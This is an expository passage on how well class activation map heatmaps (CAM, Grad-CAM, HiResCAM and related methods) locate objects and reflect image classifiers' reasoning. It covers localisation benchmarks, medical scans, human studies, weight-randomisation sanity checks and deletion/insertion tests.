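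## Whether the heatmaps fall on the objects

Researchers can check a method's heatmaps against objects that people have marked in the pictures, whatever weights the method uses. Zhou and colleagues tested CAM this way when they introduced it. Researchers call the task *weakly supervised localisation* because the network has to find objects even though its training labels don't give their positions.

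### From a heatmap to a box

ImageNet marks an object's position with a box, so the heatmap has to be converted to a box too. Zhou and colleagues kept every pixel with a value above 20% of the map's maximum, then drew the tightest box around the largest connected region of those pixels.

The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the marked box is at least 0.5. A smaller box with the right centre and proportions passes if it has at least 71% of the marked box's width and height, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A box around a dog's head that covers a quarter of the dog's marked box scores 0.25 and fails, even if every highlighted pixel lies on the dog.

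In ImageNet's top-5 version of the test, the network makes five guesses, each with a class and a box. It passes if one guess has both the right class and a good enough box. The error rate therefore includes mistakes in both naming and locating the object.

### CAM and Grad-CAM on ImageNet

The best network in the CAM study, a GoogLeNet with global average pooling, had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% on ImageNet's validation pictures. For the other 57.0%, its five guesses included the right class with a good box. The right class was among the guesses for 86.8% of the pictures, so when the network found the class, its box was good about two thirds of the time.

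On the test pictures the error was 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 37.1% with rules they had found helpful on the validation pictures. They submitted a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes, and one loose box for the third. The heatmaps did not change, but a second box for the same class gave another chance to match the object's size.

| Network | Did training use boxes? | Top-5 localisation error, test pictures |
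|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with CAM, one box per class | No | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM, hand-tuned box rules | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

In 2015 it was surprising that a network trained without boxes came within three points of an AlexNet trained with them. But AlexNet was a much weaker classifier than GoogLeNet, and the gap to a GoogLeNet trained with boxes was more than ten points.

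Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, had already located objects with a network trained on image-level labels. Their network used the maximum of each map instead of the average. They tested it on cluttered scenes from two datasets, with 20 and 80 object classes, and reported that it predicted the approximate locations of objects but not their extents.

Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to capture an object's extent better than max pooling. When they trained GoogLeNet with each, its top-5 localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. Some of this difference comes from classification. Among pictures whose class the network found, the box was accurate in 65.7% of cases with average pooling and 63.6% with max pooling, so averaging seems to help by only about two points.

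Grad-CAM's results need the same correction. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an unaltered VGG-16, with a threshold of 15% of the maximum, and compared it with CAM on the altered VGG. Grad-CAM had the lower top-1 localization error (56.5% against 57.2%), and CAM had the lower top-5 error (45.1% against 46.4%). But the unaltered network also named more pictures correctly on its first guess. Of the pictures that each network named correctly, Grad-CAM gave a good box for 62.5% and CAM for 64.3%. Grad-CAM's lower top-1 error therefore came from leaving the classifier intact rather than from locating objects better.

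### Later methods under equal tuning

Many researchers then tried to make the maps cover more of the object. Several of their methods hid the most informative regions during training, so the network had to learn from other regions. Published top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues found that most of this progress was illusory. Earlier papers had used different thresholds and network designs, and some had picked their settings by looking at results on the test pictures. Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and five later methods with three network designs on three datasets. They tried 30 random settings for each method and picked the best one using the same small set of pictures with marked objects. They then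 scored every method at its own best threshold.

With each method at its best threshold, CAM averaged 63.8% and the best of the later methods averaged 64.0%. The choice of threshold explains much of the earlier progress. Hiding parts of the image during training makes the heatmap flatter, so more of it passes a fixed threshold and the box gets larger.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
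| A blob at the centre of every picture | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| The best later method on that dataset | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% |
| A network trained on the marked pictures | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

The first two columns give the share of correct boxes, and the third is a pixel-level score against object outlines. The centred blob is the same for every picture, but on birds it comes within about nine points of CAM because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle. The network in the last row was trained on the same five or ten marked pictures per class that the other methods used only for tuning. Training on even a few boxes appears to work better than using them only for tuning.

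In an extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the same group revised the box score to average over overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and to consider every highlighted region instead of only the largest. CAM then had the highest average of all six methods. On OpenImages, CAM also scored 60.5%, against 57.5% for the best of the maps made from the gradients of single pixels.

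Even equal tuning uses boxes to choose the trained network, which gives CAM help that its users usually lack. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) chose a trained ResNet-50 by its classification accuracy instead of by boxes. CAM's share of correct boxes fell from 70.4% to 29.4% on birds, and from 64.1% to 46.8% on ImageNet. Both of the lower figures are below those of the centred blob.

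The drop occurs because localisation was best early in training and then got worse, while classification kept improving. A user who picks the most accurate network, as most people would, may therefore get maps that fit the objects poorly.

The highest point of the map locates the object much more reliably than the box drawn from the map. Murtaza and colleagues checked whether CAM's peak fell inside the marked box for classifiers trained to the end on labels alone. It did for 98.0% of the bird test pictures and 89.0% of the ImageNet pictures. Most box errors are therefore about how far the object extends rather than where it is.

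### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

Sabaghi and Oramas (2026), in *TriLite*, report the best results so far on both datasets. Their system draws a correct box for 77.9% of ImageNet pictures and 98.5% of bird pictures, whether or not it classifies them correctly. They report 59.0% and 55.1% for CAM. CAM scored higher with the same VGG design when methods were tuned equally, at 61.1% and 71.1%, but the improvement is large by either comparison.

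TriLite, which now has the best localisation, keeps a DINOv2 transformer fixed and trains a small module that sorts patches of the picture into foreground, background and ambiguous. During training, the foreground patches must be enough to identify the class, and a penalty applies if the background patches also indicate it. A separate layer predicts the class from the transformer's summary of the whole picture, so the foreground map plays no part in the classification and cannot explain it.

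*Region-CAM* (2025) continues the work on heatmaps from ordinary convolutional classifiers. Its variant gave better bounding boxes than three other methods on a standard VGG-16, whatever the threshold.

In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on the bird species and measured its Grad-CAM heatmaps. The peak of the map was inside the bird's box in 96.6% of test pictures, but the revised box score was only 58.4%. Choe and colleagues report that a centred blob scores 54.4% on that measure. A decade after CAM, the outline of an ordinary classifier's heatmap is still little better than a guess at a bird's size and position.

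Liang and colleagues then used the birds' boxes in training. They added a gate that multiplies the activations at each grid position by a value between 0 and 1, and trained it to give high values inside the box. Although they never trained the heatmap itself, its box score rose to 71.5%, while classification accuracy barely changed (from 74.9% to 74.8%). Training on the boxes through a class activation map raised the score further, to 76.9%, but lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

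In a control experiment, the gate was trained on the boxes but the classifier did not use it. The score still reached 68.3%, so most of the improvement came from changes in the underlying activation maps. With boxes taken from other pictures, the score was 61.9%, so a simple bias towards the centre cannot be the main cause. Two networks can therefore identify birds equally well but differ greatly in how well their heatmaps fit the birds.

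### Parts and surroundings

Heatmaps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the map for a briard (a breed of sheepdog) or a hen covers the head, and the map for a barbell covers the plates. A network trained on image-level labels isn't rewarded for finding the rest of the dog when the head is enough to identify it.

The choice of classes can make this worse. Every picture in the bird dataset shows a bird, so features common to all birds don't help tell the species apart. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is why networks trained on it attend only to parts of the bird. They suggest adding pictures without birds, which would make the rest of the body informative too.

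Maps can also spread to the surroundings. A map for "train" might include the rails, since few photographs of trains leave them out. Choe and colleagues analyse a similar case with ducks and water. They treat a heatmap as an estimate, for each patch of the picture, of how likely the label is given that patch alone. Even if every estimate is exactly right, a threshold can separate the duck from the background only if each part of the duck is at least as strong a clue as each part of the background. For the feet, this means

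*p*(duck | feet) ≥ *p*(duck | water)

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 patches of water, 600 of them from pictures labelled "duck". It also contains 100 patches of webbed feet, 40 of them from duck pictures and the rest from pictures of geese and swans. A correct map has the value 0.6 on water and 0.4 on feet. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the water and drops the feet, a threshold of 0.3 keeps both, and no threshold keeps the feet without the water.

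Different training pictures can solve this problem, but a better network or heatmap method cannot. Adding another 1,000 patches of water from pictures without ducks lowers the value for water to 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.3, so a threshold of 0.35 keeps only the feet.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a creeper, a small bird that climbs tree trunks. In the ordinary network's heatmap, only 41% of the total value was inside the bird's bounding box, and much of the rest was on the bark. After training with boxes, the share inside was 65%.

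### Medical scans

In medicine, where a heatmap falls matters for its own sake, because a doctor may use it to look for the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, summarises two larger tests on chest X-rays. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight kinds of heatmap on X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and concluded that the use of heatmaps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with a human benchmark across several network designs. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the benchmark.

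The results for three-dimensional scans are worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D version of ResNet, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 maps highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core. This was one radiologist's judgement of one network design, but zero out of 150 leaves little doubt about that network. The results for birds are better partly because a bird usually fills much of the photograph, while a lesion may be smaller than a single position of the grid.

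Liang and colleagues extended their experiment to chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. As an example, they showed the X-ray with the median improvement among 491, to avoid showing their best case. The ordinary network's heatmap had 23% of its total value inside the radiologist's box, compared with 40% for the network trained with boxes. Both networks classified the X-ray correctly even though most of each map's value was outside the box, so a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is on the disease.

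### What people could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also asked whether their maps help people. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a fine-grained map from a method called guided backpropagation. Neither study tested the plain heatmaps most people know as Grad-CAM.

In the first study, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw maps made from photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each map depicted. They were right in 61.2% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. Weighting the pixels by the class clearly helps, but 61.2% is not very high when random guessing would be right half the time.

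In the second study, which measured trust, 54 workers saw one map from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, the more accurate network, for each picture. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could judge the networks only by their maps. VGG-16 scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

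Workers could pick out the better network with either kind of map. Guided backpropagation already produced most of the effect, though its maps look nearly the same for every class. The workers may have preferred the network with the neater pictures. If so, they were judging the maps' plausibility, and that judgement happened to be right for these two networks.

In a third example, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a VGG-16 they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test pictures. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers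 included more female doctors and male nurses in the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

### Why location cannot settle faithfulness

A heatmap that misses the object can still be a good explanation, as with the network that recognises bedrooms by their curtains. If someone had marked the doctors' and nurses' stethoscopes and uniforms as the correct regions, the maps on faces would have failed the test, even though they showed what was actually wrong with the network. The creeper's map may also be accurate, if the network has learned that this bird is usually on bark. The box score alone is not enough to tell whether this is the case or the heatmap method made an error.

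Low scores on medical scans are just as ambiguous. A heatmap may miss the lesion because the explanation method is poor, or because the network diagnoses the disease from something else in the scan. A doctor should worry in either case, but the first problem calls for a different heatmap method and the second for a different network.

Falling on the object is also weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the network's reasoning. The centred blob gives a correct box for 59.7% of birds without using a network, so a method could score well without reflecting that reasoning. Liang and colleagues found the peak on the bird in nearly every picture, but the pictures are close-ups, so many other possible peaks would also fall on the bird.

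Even a faithful map on the right object may not explain why the network chose one class over another. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, made class activation maps for photographs of 40 kinds of action. For each picture, they drew a square window around the peak of the map for the true class, and another around the peak for the highest-scoring wrong class. The two windows overlapped, with an average intersection over union of 0.638. The map for "writing on a book", for instance, highlighted people's hands when they were writing, but also when they were reading or cutting vegetables. The hands may have raised all these scores, so the maps could all be faithful. But a reader who sees a red patch on the hands learns little about why the network answered "writing" and not "cutting vegetables".

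The same problem arises when the network is badly wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the two animals, which they count as a sign that the method is robust. Both maps would pass a localisation test, but someone who saw only the maps could not tell that the network now gave each animal a probability of almost zero.

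## Testing heatmaps where the right answer is known

Researchers can separate errors in the explanation method from quirks of the network by building a network that cannot use part of the image. If a heatmap highlights that part, the error comes from the explanation method.

### A network that ignores the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with their modified VGG-16. Before training, they set the classifier's weights for the lower part of the grid to zero, and they kept them there. The bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, therefore cannot affect the output.

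The restricted network still classifies well. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the restriction. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. The researchers think the loss is small because ImageNet pictures usually have their subject in the middle.

Their theorem about untrained networks had given them reason to expect that Grad-CAM might highlight areas the network ignores. The theorem assumes that the final layer ignores the lower half of the grid, but its lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value is the same for equally bright patches in either half. Grad-CAM gives each unit a single weight for its whole activation map, so activity in the ignored half gets the same weight as activity that the network uses.

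To test whether the problem persists after training, the researchers needed pictures with something worth highlighting in the ignored part. They chose 100 of ImageNet's 398 animal classes at random and made two sets of 100 pictures, with one animal near the top and another of the same kind at the bottom. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce photographs of one animal stacked on another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the ignored part.

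They scored each heatmap by squaring all its values, dividing the sum of squares in the ignored part by the sum for the whole map, and taking the square root. The table gives the average score times 100. A map with no activity in the ignored part scores 0. An evenly spread map scores about 49, because the ignored part covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
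|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| An evenly spread map | 49 | 49 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A map that scores 22.7, the average for Grad-CAM, has about 5% of its squared values in the ignored part, although the score is easy to misread as a percentage of the heatmap. Typical values there are about 41% as high as in the rest of the map, so a reader would see a weaker but noticeable patch on an animal that had no influence on the prediction. Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that keep the class score high when the finished map masks the picture, did worse than Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than an evenly spread map. It displays the most prominent pattern in the activations, and an animal can be prominent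 whether or not the classifier uses it.

HiResCAM avoids this error because it multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position. Where the classifier's weights are zero, the gradient and the map are zero too. This works even though the network has three fully connected layers, a design for which HiResCAM has no general guarantee. LayerCAM, which the researchers did not test, would also score zero at this layer, since it too uses the gradient at each position. However, HiResCAM's enlarged map leaves blank some places that did affect the score.

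Grad-CAM cannot fail in this way at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling. The classifier receives only the average of each unit's activation map, so the same weight applies to every position in the map. Each position contributes in proportion to its activation, or not at all if the weight is zero. The weights therefore cannot remove the contribution of the bottom rows while keeping that of the top rows.

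This limits how far the result applies. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet end in pooling, while VGG and AlexNet do not. ResNet averages its activation maps before the final layer, which rules out the masking that the theorem assumes. Yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the theorem's restriction to a single final layer by pointing out that such designs have been dominant since ResNet.

The experiment proves that most of these methods can highlight something a trained network did not use. It doesn't show how large the error is in an ordinary VGG, where few weights are exactly zero. The researchers did not set out to fool any particular method, although a network can be trained to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps.

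### How far Grad-CAM departs from the network's calculation

Draelos and Carin tested networks that are closer to those in ordinary use, because all their weights were learned in training. The networks have a single final layer and no pooling, so the exact contribution of each grid position to the class score is known. The researchers measured the distance between Grad-CAM's map and these contributions as the square root of the sum of squared differences over the grid.

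The test used 1,449 photographs of 20 kinds of object. In ResNet-34, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. In DenseNet-121, it ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes. Airplanes, birds, cats and dogs had the four largest distances in both networks. A perfect map would have a distance of zero, so Grad-CAM's maps are wrong, but without a reference point for a bad map, we can't tell how badly they would mislead anyone.

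In 3,750 answers comparing pairs of maps, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be the smoother or rounder one for all 20 kinds of object, and the bigger one for 16. Averaging the gradients seems to spread the highlight beyond what the network used. Potted plants were among the exceptions on size. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used the plant's surroundings.

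Grad-CAM's maps also fitted the objects slightly better. In ResNet-34, with the best threshold for each method and object, their average intersection over union with the objects' outlines was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap does not test an explanation method, but can help to judge a network once the method has been proved exact for that network. By this reasoning, HiResCAM's low overlap suggests that ResNet-34 relied partly on the background, though it could also mean that the network used only part of each object, such as a dog's head.

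### Randomising the weights

Few networks have an exact answer to compare a heatmap with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a less demanding test that works for any network. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, working from the output down through 17 blocks of layers until every weight was random. After each block, it compared the new heatmap with the original. A separate version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

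They also trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with each picture. These networks got more than 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their heatmaps should therefore look different from those of networks trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed, because its maps changed as the weights became random and broke up into more disconnected patches with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps looked almost the same even when no learned weight remained. The two studies in which people used heatmaps to tell classes apart and to pick the better of two networks both used Guided Grad-CAM, so much of the fine detail those people saw probably came from the picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

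Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. The two look strikingly similar, so someone who sees the crisp outline of a bird can easily mistake it for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Passing it does not make a map faithful, however. The theorem about untrained networks implies that a random network's Grad-CAM map tends to highlight bright regions. This map can look like a sensible explanation even when it differs enough from the trained network's map for Grad-CAM to pass.

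The verdict also depends on how one measures change. The structural similarity index, one of the measures used, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, so the evidence for passing Grad-CAM comes from the other comparisons.

### Objections to the randomisation test

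Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that structural similarity rewards noise. For two patches *A* and *B* from the maps before and after randomisation, the index contains the factor

(2 × covariance of *A* and *B* + *C*) ÷ (variance of *A* + variance of *B* + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks with respect to single pixels look much like noise, and this helps them to pass. It may also be why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did poorly on this measure.

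Another objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that maps of a VGG-16 with random upper layers still highlighted the outline of a fish and ignored the water.

Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the larger one raises that unit's output, the smaller one has only about a 3% chance of raising it as much. A map that reflects the activations will therefore keep highlighting many of the same places, whatever the new weights are.

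In a ResNet, information can also bypass the randomised layer, because skip connections add a layer's input to its output. When the researchers randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The heatmap should then stay similar too, because the network is still doing much the same thing, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful to the network.

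The randomisation test can also rank methods in the opposite order from other tests. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did much better than the plain gradient and two related methods that do well on it. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether it responds at all. Given their objections, a failure is harder to interpret, since a method may fail partly because the network has barely changed, and fine comparisons between methods that pass are worthless.

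### Maps that survive a random classifier

*SVD-Fusion CAM* applied the test to brain scans, using an EfficientNet-B1 network that identified the type of tumour, or its absence, in 97.9% of test scans. The researchers randomised the network's weights from the output downward and measured the rank correlation between each map before and after. They averaged the absolute correlations over 60 scans and five sets of random weights.

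| Method | Classifier only | Classifier and later convolutional blocks | Most convolutional blocks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

In the random-classifier column, the Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps barely changed, even though the network could no longer distinguish one tumour from another. Only the classifier was randomised, so the convolutional layers kept their learned weights and produced the same activation maps as before. Eigen-CAM uses only activation maps, so its correlation had to be exactly 1.

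Although LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients, which depend on the classifier, their heatmaps probably change so little because both methods discard negative gradients. The weights can then only add activation maps together. A sum of several hundred maps with positive weights looks much like the overall activity of the layer, whatever the exact weights are. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep the negative gradients, so new weights can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it.

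The Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps depend on the features the network has learned, but hardly on how the classifier uses those features to choose between classes. When the researchers also randomised convolutional blocks (the other two columns), the correlations fell to between 0.39 and 0.58, whereas an edge detector's would have stayed at 1. *SVD-Fusion CAM* likens both methods to edge detectors and attributes their maps largely to image structure rather than to anything the network learned, which these results do not support.

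A map like this shows where the layer is active, which often helps with finding things. On the full set of 859 tumour scans, the peak of the LayerCAM map was inside the tumour 30.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. But the map would probably highlight the same place if the network had called the scan healthy. It cannot show why the network chose one type of tumour over another, or whether the classifier gives weight to the wrong feature.

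The correlations of about 0.3 for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM may be close to the lowest possible values, because the sign was ignored and even unrelated maps would average above zero. When the convolutional blocks were also random, results varied so much between sets of random weights that small differences between these methods are not meaningful.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give different maps here, even though EfficientNet ends in global average pooling, because the researchers built the maps from values taken before the layer's final nonlinear step. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only on the values that go straight into the pooling, so maps built from even a slightly different point in the network may differ.

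### Removing and restoring pixels

Another approach is to change the picture and leave the network alone. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests in 2018, *deletion* and *insertion*. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest heatmap values first and tracks the class score, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores those pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under the curve of scores, which is roughly the average score along the way.

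Suppose a network gives the bedroom picture a probability of 0.9 for "bedroom". If a map ranks the bed first, followed by the lamp and the window, removing them in that order might reduce the probability to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four probabilities average 0.375. If another map ranks the objects in the opposite order, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.625. The first map does better on the deletion test because its average is lower.

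Neither test needs anyone to mark the right region, so neither penalizes a map for correctly showing that the network relies on curtains. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports results from both tests on 180 photographs of everyday objects and 180 brain scans, using an EfficientNet for each set.

| Method | Deletion, photographs (lower is better) | Insertion, photographs (higher is better) | Deletion, scans | Insertion, scans |
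|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| LayerCAM | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Of these five methods, HiResCAM was the best in every column and Eigen-CAM the worst, with Grad-CAM close behind HiResCAM. The earlier test, which randomised the classifier, put the same methods at the top and bottom. That test alters the network and this one alters the picture, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone against using Eigen-CAM to explain a decision.

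The main weakness of deletion and insertion is that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the bed in a photograph with a grey hole removes the bed but also adds a grey shape with sharp edges, and either change could cause a fall in the score. Binder and colleagues chose to blur the region instead of blanking it because blurring keeps the colours natural and makes the edges less harsh. They point out that different ways of altering a region give different results, and that no single way is the right one.

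The two tests can give conflicting results for the same map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* proposes a method that combines a coarse layer with a finer one. On the brain scans, this method had the highest insertion score, 0.85, but its deletion score, 0.51, was worse than Grad-CAM's. The researchers say that deletion guided by a finely detailed map removes scattered pixels, which damages the scan less coherently than removing one solid block, and that deletion is generally unreliable for medical scans. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

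One remedy is to remove the supposedly important regions from the training pictures and retrain the network. Pictures with holes are then familiar to it, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. But the retrained network may have learned to use other evidence, in which case we can infer little from its accuracy about what the original network relied on.

Deletion and insertion remain the usual tests of faithfulness despite these problems. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for methods that search directly for a good score. A typical search divides the picture into about 64 regions. It tries adding each region in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it has ranked them all. This takes about 4,000 runs of the network per picture, whereas Grad-CAM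 needs one run forward and one backward.

When a method searches for the regions that produce a high score, a high insertion score is weak evidence that the method is faithful, because the search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. The search may also find a combination of regions that happens to score highly on a mostly blank picture, even if the network relied on something else in the complete one. On pictures that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, the best method that Gu and colleagues tested had an insertion score of 0.848, compared with 0.841 for the ordinary search, but its deletion score was worse, at 0.142 compared with 0.130.

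Like a heatmap, a ranking of regions by individual value can miss ones that are informative only in combination. Gu and colleagues therefore also search for the best set of a fixed number of regions.

### Heatmaps at 90 stages of training

Most of these tests use one or two fully trained networks, so their results might depend on how well those networks were trained. To check this, Göller, Amjad and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved each network at ten stages of training (*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, 2026). This gave 90 model states, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

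They tested Grad-CAM and a newer method called CRAFT, which splits a layer's activations into recurring patterns and estimates how much each pattern contributes to the prediction. To measure faithfulness, they correlated the importance each method assigned to a feature with the change in the prediction when they removed that feature. For both methods and all three designs, the correlation showed no consistent trend as accuracy rose.

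CRAFT's scores on two other measures did rise with accuracy in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but not in VGG16. These measures track the effect of removing CRAFT's most important patterns, with and without retraining. The researchers did not apply them to Grad-CAM, so the paper's general statement that more complex designs give more faithful explanations as training progresses is based only on CRAFT.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps did change in other ways during training. In VGG16, and to a lesser extent in ResNet50, they became more compact. They also became much more sensitive to small changes in the picture. ConvNeXt's maps were the most stable and became only slightly more sensitive late in training. The abstract says sensitivity fell in the two complex designs, but the detailed results show it rising with accuracy. A more accurate network can therefore produce heatmaps that are more compact but less stable.

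The randomisation scores for Grad-CAM were zero or very small at every stage, which would normally count as an excellent result. But Göller and colleagues suspected that noise had lowered the scores, much as Binder and colleagues had warned, and judged these versions of the test unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

The 90 states come from only nine training runs, and states from the same run have much in common. The study would probably have detected a large, steady improvement in Grad-CAM's faithfulness, but it could easily have missed a small one. There is little reason to expect an improvement in ResNet50 because, before clipping, the map divides the class score exactly at every stage of training, even when the network predicts poorly.
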